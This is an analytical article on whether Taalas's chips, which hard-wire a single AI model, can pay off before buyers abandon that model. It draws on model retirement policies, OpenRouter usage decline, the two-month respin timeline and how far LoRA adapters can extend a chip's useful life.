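A buyer who adopted every new Opus would keep each one for about ten weeks, which is too short even by Bajic's estimate. One who adopted every second Sonnet would keep each for more than seven months. Not every release is worth switching to, since Tunguz found that large gains at the frontier came about every three and a half months, with smaller ones in between.

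### Retirement by the developer

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum notice period of 60 days. Google Cloud announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out and blocks new access a month before that date.

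Customers sometimes get less time than these policies suggest. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o mini, half its stated minimum for generally available models. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026 and eight weeks later began sending all requests for it to version 3.8. But most models last much longer than that.

| Model | Released | Shutdown | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
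| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 30 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) also reports a median of sixteen months for models sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. The two models in the table that lasted longest are small and cheap, which is encouraging for Taalas because small models are the easiest to fit on a chip. But Claude Haiku 3.5, also small, lasted only sixteen months.

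Speech recognition has changed more slowly. OpenAI began selling access to its transcription model Whisper in March 2023 and plans to stop in February 2027, almost four years later. It also published Whisper's weights, so customers who still want the model can run it themselves.

Retirement dates affect only customers who rent a model from its developer. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a company that has downloaded it. Taalas needs a model's weights to design the chip's wiring. The developer of a closed model keeps those weights secret, so Taalas could put Claude on a chip, for example, only with Anthropic's consent.

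Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make those models available again one day, but it is keeping the weights itself. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown, which would also leave the weights with OpenAI. A developer would have reason to worry about selling chips that contain its weights, since people have read the contents of old mask ROMs under a microscope. Doing that to a modern chip would be far harder, but a cautious developer might still insist on keeping the chips in its own data centres.

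A developer that ran a model on fixed-model chips would have less reason to retire it. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. Shutting down fixed-model chips would free electricity and rack space, but the chips couldn't run the new model.

### Usage after newer models arrive

OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one string of text, so its records show how quickly buyers leave a model when switching is easy. Zhang and colleagues followed 62 frontier versions, models that ranked in the top tenth for capability when they were released. They measured each version's share of the marketplace's revenue starting about a month after launch, when developers had had time to adopt it. The median version lost half its starting share within twelve weeks and kept about 4% of its starting share after a year. Newer models from rival companies took most of the lost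 share.

Those figures support the analysts less than they seem to. A chip's owner cares about how much work the model still has, and a model can lose market share without losing work if the market is growing. Suppose a model earns $1 million a week in a market worth $10 million a week. A year later the market is worth $120 million a week and the model earns $920,000. Its share has fallen from 10% to less than 1%, but its chips have nearly as much work as before.

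This is roughly what happened on OpenRouter. Revenue across the marketplace grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, and the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than at the start. Prices of existing versions rarely changed, so revenue is a fair guide to usage. But the 8% figure covers only the 28 versions that were still on sale, and under a different definition of a frontier version the fall was 39%. OpenRouter also grew unusually fast. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if its revenue had grown only as fast as that of the largest AI developers, the fall would have been between 67% and 78%.

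A cloud provider that pools many customers' requests and needs 100 chips to serve a model one month after launch might need 92 a year later, or as few as 22. A company running the chips for its own work faces a different risk, because if it switches to another model, demand from new customers elsewhere won't keep its chips in use.

The rate of decline also depends heavily on what the model is used for. Zhang and colleagues measured how long a frontier version took to lose half its share of the tokens in each kind of use.

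| Use | Share of classified tokens | Time to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | no measurable decline |

The pattern fits the analysts' distinction between mature work and the rest. Programmers switch to newer models quickly, while a translation that was good enough last year is usually good enough now. The translation result probably overstates the stability, since translators keep adopting a new model for most of its first year, which hides the later decline. Uses in which a model keeps half its share for more than six months account for less than an eighth of the classified tokens, and most of that is role-play.

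OpenRouter attracts people who want the freedom to switch models, so its figures probably exaggerate how fast a typical company switches. Zhang and colleagues expect businesses with tested, integrated systems to migrate more slowly, and model developers' own consumer apps to migrate faster, since those apps usually adopt a new default model as soon as it comes out.

Some users keep the same model for months, even on OpenRouter. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, followed groups of users who had started with a given model in the same month. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of those who took up Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later. According to the study, they stayed because the model was the first to do a particular job well, so they built it into their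 systems and had little reason to rebuild. A fixed-model chip would suit users like these if a seller could identify them before they bought.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) found similar evidence in requests to open-weight models through AI Ping, a Chinese platform, in the last three months of 2025. The most heavily used entry was DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which dated from the previous winter, even though V3.1 and V3.2 were available. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, more than a year old, was still among the busier models. This snapshot can't show how fast users were leaving older models, but it does show that many were still using them.

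Surveys of large companies give the analysts some support. According to figures quoted in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), 66% of enterprise teams upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used in the past year, and 11% changed providers. Both changes are equally damaging to the owner of a fixed-model chip. If the two groups don't overlap, about three-quarters of teams adopted a different model within a year. Some may have kept the old model for part of their work, so the share that would have abandoned a chip is probably lower.

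A team that upgrades its model once a year would easily pass Bajic's test, while one that changes its coding model every quarter would barely pass.

### Reasons to stay and reasons to switch

Changing the model's name in a program takes a minute, but switching models can take much longer because a prompt that works well with one may work badly with another. Google's advice to customers, as quoted in *Gemini migration guide*, includes running load tests and, if performance drops, reworking the prompts or fine-tuning the new model until it matches the old one. Li and colleagues suggest that old versions stay in use because they have already passed this kind of testing. A company that needs three months to approve a model can't adopt a new one every ten weeks, so more frequent releases may lead it to skip more of them.

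Regulation can also keep a customer on an older model. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a post on Google's developer forum, the maker of a family wellness app said its data had to stay in Canada. The newer Gemini models appeared to be available only through global, American and European locations. The company wanted to migrate before Google's deadline but couldn't see how to do so while keeping its data in Canada.

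A congressional report from November 2026 appears at first to be the strongest evidence that models are hard to remove. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reported for The Record that the committees expected removal to take several years and cost taxpayers billions if the models became established.

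The chairmen's foreword is less definite. They apply the years and the billions to foreign technology in general, with Huawei's and ZTE's network equipment as the main precedent. They write that replacing AI models "can take months of work", and that tracing modified copies is much harder than finding a piece of equipment. Months of work would deter switching, and is long enough to keep many buyers on the same model past Bajic's three months. But the chairmen are worried about dependence on Chinese developers, which can continue through frequent upgrades. A company that replaced one Qwen model with the next every six months would be just as dependent, and would go through two sets of fixed-model chips a year.

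The report also points to a risk unrelated to quality, which is that Congress could restrict Chinese models. A company running one on GPUs could then load an American model instead, though switching would take those months of work. A company with the Chinese model in its chips would also have to replace the hardware. On the other hand, the committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Either change would give companies more reason to keep the versions they already have.

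The main reason to switch is that new models are better, cheaper or both. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 71% a year, so work that cost $100,000 would cost $29,000 a year later. Nearly all of the fall comes from new models, because developers seldom cut the prices of old ones. A customer who keeps an old model therefore misses most of the savings. This matters less to someone who already owns a chip, because the purchase price is already spent and running the old model costs only power and upkeep.

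Many buyers care more about price than about having the best model. Tunguz found that about 84% of the tokens going through OpenRouter's most popular models went to models scoring more than 10% below the leader. He expects that once a model can do a valuable job, customers will keep using it for that job. His figures don't establish that, because customers content with a cheap model can still switch to a cheaper one every few months. But the figures do suggest that a fixed-model chip doesn't need a frontier model to attract customers.

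### Llama 3.1 8B

Meta's downloadable Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 models did not include a new 8-billion-weight text model, so anyone who wanted a better model of that size than Llama 3.1 8B had to use one from another family, such as Alibaba's Qwen3. If Meta had replaced Llama 3.1 8B as often as Anthropic replaced Sonnet, it would have released four successors in the nineteen months before HC1 appeared.

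Companies including Groq, SambaNova and Cerebras still offered the model in early 2026, which suggests that it had commercial users. Chip companies may also offer it so that they can compare their speeds with those their competitors have published. *State of AI*, which used OpenRouter's data, found that models with fewer than 15 billion weights were losing share among open models, which suggests weaker demand for small models. However, small models are the ones companies most often run on their own machines, and OpenRouter's data don't include that use, so total use may have grown.

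Such a model is probably useful only for simple work, such as sorting messages, pulling names and dates out of documents or writing short replies. HC1's likely users are therefore similar to the insurer that has letters to sort.

GPT-4o mini is a rough guide to how long a model stays in use for that kind of work. OpenAI released it in the same month as Llama 3.1 8B, sold it for similar jobs and will have kept it in service for thirty months. If buyers stopped using Llama 3.1 8B at the same age, an HC1 chip put into use in February 2026 would have had eleven months of use. That is well over Bajic's three months, but nineteen of the model's thirty months would have passed before the chip was in use.

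The age of the model when the chip arrives therefore matters as much as how long buyers keep using the model. If Taalas had delivered the chip two months after Meta released the weights, as it says it can for new models, buyers could have used the chip for twenty-eight of the same thirty months. A coding model would leave much less time, because a leading model loses half its share of programming work in just over two months, according to OpenRouter's figures.

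## How quickly a new model can become a new chip

An ordinary custom chip would arrive too late for most of these models. Designing a typical one took more than two years and cost over $20 million, according to *Structured Application-Specific Integrated Circuit (ASIC) Study*, a Stanford report for the US Air Force (Dally, Balfour and colleagues, 2008). A new generation of GPUs still takes several years, according to XPU.pub. Four of the six models in the retirement table above lasted sixteen months or less, so a chip designed from scratch for any of them would have reached the factory after the model was shut down.

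Engineers spend most of that time translating a description of what the chip should do into a physical layout. They start with the description, often an ordinary computer program, and rewrite it in a hardware language that specifies what happens on every tick of the chip's clock. Software converts this into logic gates, then decides where to put each gate and how to run the wires between them. The encyclopedia article *Application-specific integrated circuit* explains that the software settles for a layout that is good enough because there are so many possible ones. Engineers then calculate how much the wires will slow each signal and check that the chip will work at the extremes of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation. If one signal arrives late, they have to change the layout and check again.

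Dally and colleagues attributed most of the development cost and time to this work, and typically less than a tenth of the cost to tooling. The work has not become easier since. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) write in *The EDA Primer* that each new manufacturing process brings more design rules, while chip companies press their engineers to cut validation from years to months.

Manufacturing adds several more months. Nvidia's Blackwell takes roughly six months to fabricate, as Cherney reported for Reuters in February 2026. The factory has to build each layer on top of the one below, so hiring more engineers doesn't speed up fabrication.

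### One base design for many models

Taalas does most of this work once. It designs a base chip with the transistors, arithmetic blocks, SRAM and outside connections already in place, and reuses it for every model that fits. The first base chip was slow to produce, and Taalas was two and a half years old when it unveiled HC1.

For each new model, Taalas changes two metal layers out of roughly 100. ServeTheHome says the two masks set the dimensions of the model's matrices as well as its weights, so models with different dimensions can use the same base. Engineers have much less to check because the standard blocks have already worked in silicon. The factory can also process the shared lower layers before anyone has chosen a model.

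The base still limits which models Taalas can use. If a developer invents a kind of layer that the standard blocks can't compute, changing the wiring won't help, and Taalas will need a new base. The same is true of a model with too many weights for the available chips. HC2 is itself a new base, so its development is weak evidence of how fast Taalas can put another model on HC1.

EE Times' *Taalas Specializes to Extremes for Extraordinary Token Speed* traces the method to the structured ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits, or chips made for one purpose) of the early 2000s. The maker of a structured ASIC designs and tests a standard array of circuits, and each customer specifies only how a few upper layers connect them. Around 2004, Electronicstalk reported that the chip company eASIC had finished designing its first array and that a full product family was due early the next year.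 An analyst told the site that rising costs and longer design times had created the demand.

Other chipmakers have used the technique for specialised work. Sandia National Laboratories' *ViArray* (2021) describes radiation-hardened chips that engineers customise through the vertical connections between metal layers. The base arrays are already qualified, which lowers the risk of each new design. According to Tekmos' *Mixed Signal ASICs*, the company can often start processing wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips, before the customer's design is complete. This saves about five weeks, and a later revision usually needs only two masks.

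The two-layer respin, which makes a new version of a chip by changing some of its masks, is a credible idea, though Taalas is unusual in using it to store billions of weights. Dally and colleagues used "structured ASIC" for a different kind of chip, built from ready-made blocks that software could configure in seconds. Like a GPU, their design would not have required manufacturing a new chip when a customer's needs changed.

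### From final weights to a serving rack

A model has to go through eight stages before it can serve users from a new chip.

1. **Conversion and rounding.** Taalas rounds the weights to a format the chip can store, tests how much quality the model has lost, and generates the wiring pattern. The Daily Pac's *Taalas is replacing programmable GPUs* (2026), a blog post, says the system produces a chip design in roughly a week. It cites no source for the figure.
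2. **Checking.** Engineers confirm that the pattern contains the right weights and that signals will arrive on time. They can compare a simulation of the chip with the rounded model running in software. An error that reaches the metal is permanent.
3. **Mask making.** A specialist shop makes the plates for the two changed layers. The plates for the other layers already exist.
4. **Remaining wafer processing.** TSMC prints the two custom layers and any layers above them. Bajic told Cherney that TSMC needs about two months to complete a chip customised for a particular model.
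5. **Testing.** The factory tests the chips on the wafer and rejects those with serious defects.
6. **Packaging.** Another line cuts up the wafer, mounts the good chips and tests them again. This should be quicker for HC1 than for Blackwell, because HC1 has no HBM stacks to attach.
7. **Board assembly.** A manufacturer puts the chips on cards and the cards in servers.
8. **Data-centre qualification.** The buyer runs the servers under load and checks that their answers are as good as those it approved.

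ServeTheHome mentions packaging, card assembly and testing as further work but gives no durations. A model that needs several different chips can't run in full until the last of them is ready.

The last stage doesn't have to add much time if the buyer prepares for it. A GPU can run a copy of the model with the same rounded weights, so the buyer can test the quality of its answers while the chips are being made, leaving only the hardware checks for when they arrive.

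### What the two months cover

Sources use Taalas's two-month figure in at least three ways. In Bajic's article, the two months run from when Taalas receives a previously unseen model to when that model exists in hardware. The Next Platform says customers can get from weights to working cards in two months, through a process Taalas developed with TSMC. By that account, the two months include everything except installing and qualifying the cards.

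Cherney's report applies the same two months to TSMC's work alone, so the conversion, checking and board assembly would take extra time. SiliconANGLE calls the two months Taalas's "tape-out time". Tape-out is when a company sends its finished design to the factory, so on this reading manufacturing would begin only after the two months. That is hard to reconcile with Bajic's article and both interviews, so SiliconANGLE is probably using the term loosely.

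AnySilicon's *AMD to Acquire Taalas, Adding Model-Specific Silicon to Its AI Inference Strategy* (2026) says a change of model requires another manufacturing cycle and estimates the turnaround at about two months. XPU.pub gives a slightly longer figure of less than three months for programming the masks. Neither breaks its figure down by stage.

If Cherney's version is right, the total could be about five months. The table shows one way to reach that figure. Only the conversion and wafer processing times have a source, and the others are rough estimates.

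| Stage | Source for duration | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion and rounding | The Daily Pac | 1 week |
| Checking | None | 2 weeks |
| Mask making | None | 1 week |
| Remaining wafer processing | Cherney | 9 weeks |
| Testing and packaging | None | 3 weeks |
| Board assembly | None | 2 weeks |
| Data-centre qualification | None | 4 weeks |
| Total | | 22 weeks |

Either version probably depends on a stock of part-finished wafers. A common industry rule of thumb is that a factory needs a day or more per layer, so 100 layers would take over three months from a blank wafer. Bajic told Cherney that Taalas assembles a nearly complete chip and then customises two metal layers. The trade site SemiMedia takes this to mean that Taalas prepares most of the layers in advance. Bajic might have meant only that the design is nearly complete, but then two months would be very fast for manufacturing.

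Two months is a long time for two layers, which the factory would finish within a week at a day or two each. The custom layers may lie beneath several others that TSMC still has to add, or the two months may include making the masks and packaging the chips. The second explanation would support The Next Platform's version. Taalas has kept the details of its design secret, so an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

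Keeping wafers in stock would be a sensible precaution. Until the factory adds the custom layers, a wafer can be made into chips for any model that suits the base, so the stock would keep its value until Taalas moved to a new base, even if a particular model lost popularity. Somebody would have to pay for the wafers before they were needed, and the size of the stock would limit how many chips Taalas could deliver quickly. A wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of HC1, so an order for 100,000 chips would take nearly 1,700 wafers, even if every chip worked.

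None of these accounts mentions whether TSMC gives Taalas's wafers priority. Chip factories commonly charge extra to move a customer's wafers ahead of others. This is practical for a small batch but much harder for thousands of wafers, so the first working cards might arrive in two months and the rest of a large order much later. AMD is one of TSMC's major customers and may be able to secure more capacity than a startup with 25 employees.

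Futurum expects AMD to shorten the process. AMD has been evaluating design tools from Synopsys that use AI agents, and Futurum thinks combining them with Taalas's automated system could make two months "look conservative". But Cherney's report implies that TSMC's work takes up nearly all of the two months, in which case better design software would save very little time. Futurum also says Taalas has proved it can ship silicon in two months, but the same article lists the two-month figure among the claims that still need validation in production.

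### Promises and deliveries since February 2026

Taalas has publicly demonstrated one model on one base. To show that a respin takes two months, it would have to put a second model on HC1 and publish when it received the weights and when it began serving users.

In his February article, Bajic promised a mid-sized reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. He expected it to reach Taalas's labs in the spring and the company's online service shortly afterwards. A frontier model on HC2 would follow, with deployment planned for the winter.

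In interviews that month, the company gave a somewhat different schedule. The Next Platform reported that Taalas would have a 20-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on a chip by summer and a frontier-class model running across many cards by the end of the year, and named Llama and DeepSeek as candidates. The summer plan can't be quite right as reported, since Meta never released Llama 3.1 in that size. Cherney wrote that Taalas planned to have a processor that could run a cutting-edge model such as GPT-5.2 by the end of 2026. Taalas would need OpenAI's consent to use GPT-5.2 itself.

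| Promise in February 2026 | Due | Later coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized reasoning model on HC1 | Labs in spring, online service soon after | The August and November reports below don't mention it |
| 20-billion-weight model on one chip | Summer | Still a target in August |
| Frontier model on HC2 | End of year or winter | Deadline not yet passed in early December |

When AMD announced the purchase in August, ServeTheHome still described the HC1 demonstrator as Taalas's current hardware and said the biggest open question was how quickly it would turn into shipping products. AnySilicon also said HC1 was not a production chip. 凤凰网科技's *AMD出手收购Taalas* (2026) reported that HC2 was planned for that summer, and SiliconANGLE described HC2 only as a chip aimed at models of about 20 billion weights. In November, 박 reported that the purchase had closed but did not mention HC2 or a second model.

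This record gives some reason to doubt the schedule. With a two-month turnaround, Taalas should easily have been able to show the spring model by August, when it had good reason to advertise it. But the spring promise concerned Taalas's own labs, so the company may have met it without an announcement. The negotiations with AMD may also have changed its priorities, and a short news report about an acquisition could easily leave out a product. HC2 was not yet late in early December, because winter had barely begun.

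Willison (2026) presumed from HC1's custom rounding that Taalas had "quite a long lead time" for new models. HC1 launched nineteen months after the release of Llama 3.1 8B, but that gap is weaker evidence of a long lead time than it looks, because it includes the development of the base, which Taalas doesn't have to repeat. The choice of such an old model is harder to explain. If a respin took two months, Taalas could have launched HC1 in February 2026 with a model released as late as the previous December. It may have preferred to prove the design with a model it already knew well.

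### How much of a model's life is left

How much the wait for chips matters depends on how long the buyer wants to use the model. If the buyer wants it for L months after release and the chips arrive after T months, the chips can serve for L − T months, which is (L − T)/L of that period, or none of it if T is greater than L. The table compares The Next Platform's figure of two months with the slower estimate of five.

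| Buyer wants the model for | Chips arrive after 2 months | Chips arrive after 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months of use (67%) | 1 month of use (17%) |
| 12 months | 10 months of use (83%) | 7 months of use (58%) |
| 30 months | 28 months of use (93%) | 25 months of use (83%) |

To reach Bajic's threshold of about three months of use, a buyer would need to want the model for at least five months after release if chips took two months, and for at least eight if they took five. A team that upgrades once a year would keep a model long enough in either case, but a buyer who adopts every new Claude Opus would not.

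If a wiring mistake made the first chips faulty and Taalas had to repeat a two-month respin, working chips would arrive after four months. The usable share would fall from 67% to 33% for the six-month buyer, and from 83% to 67% for the twelve-month buyer. Reusing the base makes such a mistake less likely than in a new chip.

Buyers may also add to the delay. 凤凰网科技 describes a plan in which customers would first run a model on AMD's Instinct GPUs, then move it to Taalas's chips once it had proven useful. This greatly reduces the risk of ordering chips for a model nobody wants, but a three-month trial followed by a two-month respin would take five months. A confident buyer could order the chips on the day the model is released and run the trial while TSMC made them, but might then have to abandon the order.

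During the wait, a buyer with enough GPUs can run the model on those and misses only the savings. A developer can shorten the wait because it has the final weights before the public does. If it sent them to Taalas a month before release, chips with a two-month turnaround would arrive one month after release, and the six-month buyer's usable share would rise to 83%.

The formula assumes that buyers stop using a model as soon as its replacement is due, even if chips for the next one haven't arrived. Some could keep using the old model until they do. Suppose a company wants a new model every six months and its chips take two months to make. The first set of chips arrives in month two and can run until the second set arrives in month eight. Each set is used for a full six months, but for two months of every six the company is using a model that already has a successor. That delay would be acceptable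 for sorting letters, but much less so for programming.

The Daily Pac imagines a seasonal cycle in which a company finishes a model in spring and has thousands of chips running it by summer. Even if the chips really were ready two months after the model, a company that replaced its model every three months and refused to run an outdated one would use each set of chips for only one month, which wouldn't be sensible.

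Cutting the turnaround from five months to two gives every buyer three more months of use. For the six-month buyer, this increases use from one month to four, but for the thirty-month buyer it adds only 12%. Taalas's speed therefore matters most to customers who change models often, whom the analysts already advise to stay with GPUs. For the mature workloads that the analysts consider suitable, even a five-month turnaround would leave most of the model's life to use the chip, so a replacement is unlikely to come too late, though it could still cost too much.

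## What can change without a new chip

An owner can delay replacing a chip if it can adapt to new work. Taalas has confirmed two adjustments for HC1. Bajic says users can fine-tune the model with LoRA adapters and set the size of its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. XPU.pub also describes mechanisms called codebooks and layer maps, but these appear to be the site's own inferences, and Taalas hasn't confirmed either for HC1.

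### LoRA adapters

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) changes a model's behaviour by adding a small set of numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. LoRA uses W + BA in place of a matrix W, where B and A are much thinner matrices whose values come from extra training. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. A higher rank makes B and A larger and lets them represent a wider range of changes to W.

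A GPU can work out W + BA once and store the result in place of W. A fixed-model chip can't overwrite W, so it has to do the extra multiplications for every token:

1. The hard-wired circuits multiply the incoming numbers by W.
2. Other circuits multiply the same incoming numbers by A, which produces only 16 numbers, and then multiply those by B.
3. The chip adds the two results, which gives the same answer as multiplying by W + BA.

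*Orion* (2026) uses this method on the Neural Engine, the AI processor in Apple's devices. Apple's software fixes a model's weights when it compiles a program, so new weights normally require recompiling. *Orion* supplies A and B as inputs instead, so it can swap adapters without recompiling. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes LoRA adapters in a research design for a chip with weights in read-only memory, and *TOM* (2026) calls LoRA a "conceptually ideal partner" for such chips.

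Paresh Kharya told The Next Platform that HC1 keeps adapters in the same SRAM as the KV cache. According to The Kaitchup, whose author has done contract work on fine-tuning for Taalas, "large adapters can sit on top" of the fixed weights. The SRAM's capacity limits their size. The table below shows how much cache an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B would displace. Its figures are scaled from parameter counts in *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

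| Rank | Added numbers | Memory at 16 bits | Tokens of 16-bit cache displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million | 6 MB | 45 |
| 16 | 44 million | 88 MB | 670 |
| 64 | 175 million | 350 MB | 2,700 |
| 256 | 700 million | 1,400 MB | 10,700 |

The rank-256 adapter wouldn't fit at 16 bits, because it would take up the space of more than 8,500 tokens, which is HC1's theoretical maximum. Storing it in 4-bit numbers would cut the space to a quarter. A rank-16 adapter looks practical, and a 50-gigabyte-per-second link could load a new one in about two milliseconds.

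Adapters also make it easier for customers to share chips. Thinking Machines Lab points out that one server can keep many adapters in memory and apply a different one to each customer's requests. A cloud provider could sell the same hard-wired Llama to an insurer that sorts letters and a shop that answers complaints, with a separate adapter for each. Both customers would still have to accept the same base model, but each could adjust how it behaves.

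### Codebooks and layer maps

With a codebook, the chip's read-only memory stores positions in a table instead of the weights. In XPU.pub's example, each eight-bit position picks out one of 256 entries, and each entry is a 16-bit number. The positions take half the space of the original weights, and the table is tiny. The chip loads the table into rewritable memory at start-up or while running, so an owner could change its values.

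XPU.pub says this would let a chip run fine-tuned versions of its original model, which is doubtful if only the codebook can change. If the owner changes entry 40 from 0.30 to 0.28, every weight that points to entry 40 changes too. Fine-tuning moves weights individually, so two weights that shared a value may then need different ones. Llama 3.1 8B has 224 large matrices in its layers. Even if each had its own 256-entry table, the owner could set only about 57,000 values in the whole model, fewer than half as many as in a rank-16 adapter for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Separate tables for smaller groups of weights would allow finer changes but require more rewritable memory.

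HC1's custom 3-bit format could be a codebook with eight entries, but Bajic doesn't describe it that way. XPU.pub itself suggests that standard 4-bit formats, like the one planned for HC2, may have made codebooks obsolete.

XPU.pub describes a layer map that would control how the chip's standard blocks connect by setting switches between them. The chip would load the map at start-up or while running. In principle, an owner could use a new map to skip a layer or send data through the blocks in a different order. But the map couldn't supply weights for a new layer or make a block do arithmetic that its circuits don't support.

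XPU.pub also suggests that AMD, which already makes FPGAs, could combine one with Taalas's circuits. An FPGA is a chip whose logic an owner can reconfigure after manufacture. It could compute adapters or replace an activation function, the simple operation that a model applies between its large multiplications. This would be a new product, so it wouldn't help existing HC1 owners.

### How far adapters can replace full retraining

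Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. It tried ranks from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each setup. For supervised training, in which a model learns from example answers, it used an instruction-following dataset and a reasoning dataset, then measured the models' prediction error.

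High-rank adapters learned about as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. Low-rank ones kept up at first, then fell behind as they ran out of capacity. Results also depended on which of the model's matrices had adapters. Attention matrices relate each token to earlier ones, while feed-forward matrices process each token separately and contain most of the weights. On Llama 3.1 8B, adapters with 250 million parameters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters with 240 million on the feed-forward matrices. Bajic's description of HC1 doesn't specify which matrices accept adapters.

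In reinforcement learning, where the model tries to solve problems and receives a reward for correct answers, even a rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B reached the same peak score as full fine-tuning on two sets of mathematics problems. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information the rewards contain. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. If every attempt supplied one bit, the model had only about 320,000 bits to learn, and a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million numbers to store them in.

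Later tests support most of this. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B when data were scarce, using 6,400 examples for the supervised test. The rank-1 result is less certain. The Kaitchup's *Tiny Recursive Models for Very Specific Problems* reports that it seemed to hold only partially when Hugging Face tried to reproduce it on its own model, SmolLM 3. A buyer relying on adapters would be safer with a somewhat higher rank, which HC1 probably has room for.

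Thomson Reuters sees less promise in working with a frozen model. In a technical report, the company argues that organisations can reach frontier performance by continuing to train open-weight models, and that small-scale fine-tuning, prompt engineering and added tools are limited by comparison. Its preferred method includes mid-training, an extra stage between a model's original training and its final fine-tuning. The two positions are compatible if the extra training uses enough data, because Thinking Machines Lab accepts that LoRA falls behind when the data exceed an adapter's capacity, as happens in any training that resembles a model's original training.

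By a rough calculation, a rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B could memorise at most about 88 million tokens, the equivalent of several hundred long books. This assumes that a neural network can store about two bits per weight, as research cited by Thinking Machines Lab suggests, and that typical training text contains about one bit of information per token, which is the lab's figure. An adapter of this size might hold a company's manuals and past correspondence. But leading models learn from tens of trillions of tokens, so it could not hold everything a successor model learned in its original training.

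Changing a model's tone, output format or specialised task usually takes far less information. An insurer could train an adapter on its own past decisions so that the same chip sorts letters more accurately. Adapters can also improve reasoning to some extent. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B's base model on harder mathematics, the version trained with an adapter and the version with all its weights trained both learned to check their work and to backtrack after mistakes.

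An adapter might therefore be enough to reproduce some successors. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, by applying reinforcement learning to the base model of V3. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that this training supplied 5.3 million bits of information and predicts that LoRA could reproduce the result. If so, the owner of chips hard-wired with V3's base model could have matched R1-Zero's reasoning without replacing the chips. But someone would have had to train the adapter, since developers normally publish a successor as a complete set of new weights. A successor with a new base model would still need new chips.

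An adapter that matches full fine-tuning only matches the best result from the same base model, which may be well below what a newer or larger model can do. HC1's base is also heavily rounded, which clearly harms its quality, according to the Kaitchup. An adapter trained on the rounded model could correct some of the damage, but the tests above don't show how much.

### What stays fixed

The base weights and the size of the model are permanent, so an owner can't add layers or widen the existing ones. The vocabulary is also fixed, because each token has its own row of weights. If XPU.pub is right about layer maps, an owner can partly control how the existing blocks connect, but most of the architecture is still permanent, and an adapter can't turn a text model into a speech model.

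The on-chip memory is also fixed. HC1's configurable context window presumably lets an operator choose between a few long conversations and many short ones, but the total has to fit in the SRAM left over after any adapters. This is a particular problem for reasoning, which adapters seem able to improve with few resources. Thinking Machines Lab allowed its Qwen model up to 8,192 tokens per attempt in the harder mathematics test, which is close to HC1's theoretical maximum for Llama 3.1 8B.

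Long contexts slow GPUs down too. According to a slide reproduced by AI Engineer (2025), a conference organiser, an Nvidia H100 running a Llama model the same size as HC1's peaks at 10,000 tokens a second with 1,000 tokens of context per user, but only 130 with 128,000. At the longer length, the cache takes about 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the model's weights at 16 bits, and the GPU must reread it for each new token.

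Moving the cache off the chip would remove the limit on context length but lose most of the speed. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes a design in which an ordinary processor manages the cache and the fixed chip stores nothing between steps. Even if the cache were in memory as fast as an H200's, reading 17 gigabytes per token would limit a single user to fewer than 300 tokens a second. A GPU with the same memory would also have to read the weights and could reach about 150. The fixed-model system would be about twice as fast as the GPU, compared with more than seventy times as fast on Taalas's chart.

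Activant Capital, an investment firm, reports that roughly half of all coding-agent requests exceed the longest context supported by Cerebras, which makes fast SRAM-based hardware. HC1 has far less memory than Cerebras's wafer-sized chip, so it would be unsuitable for even more of these requests.

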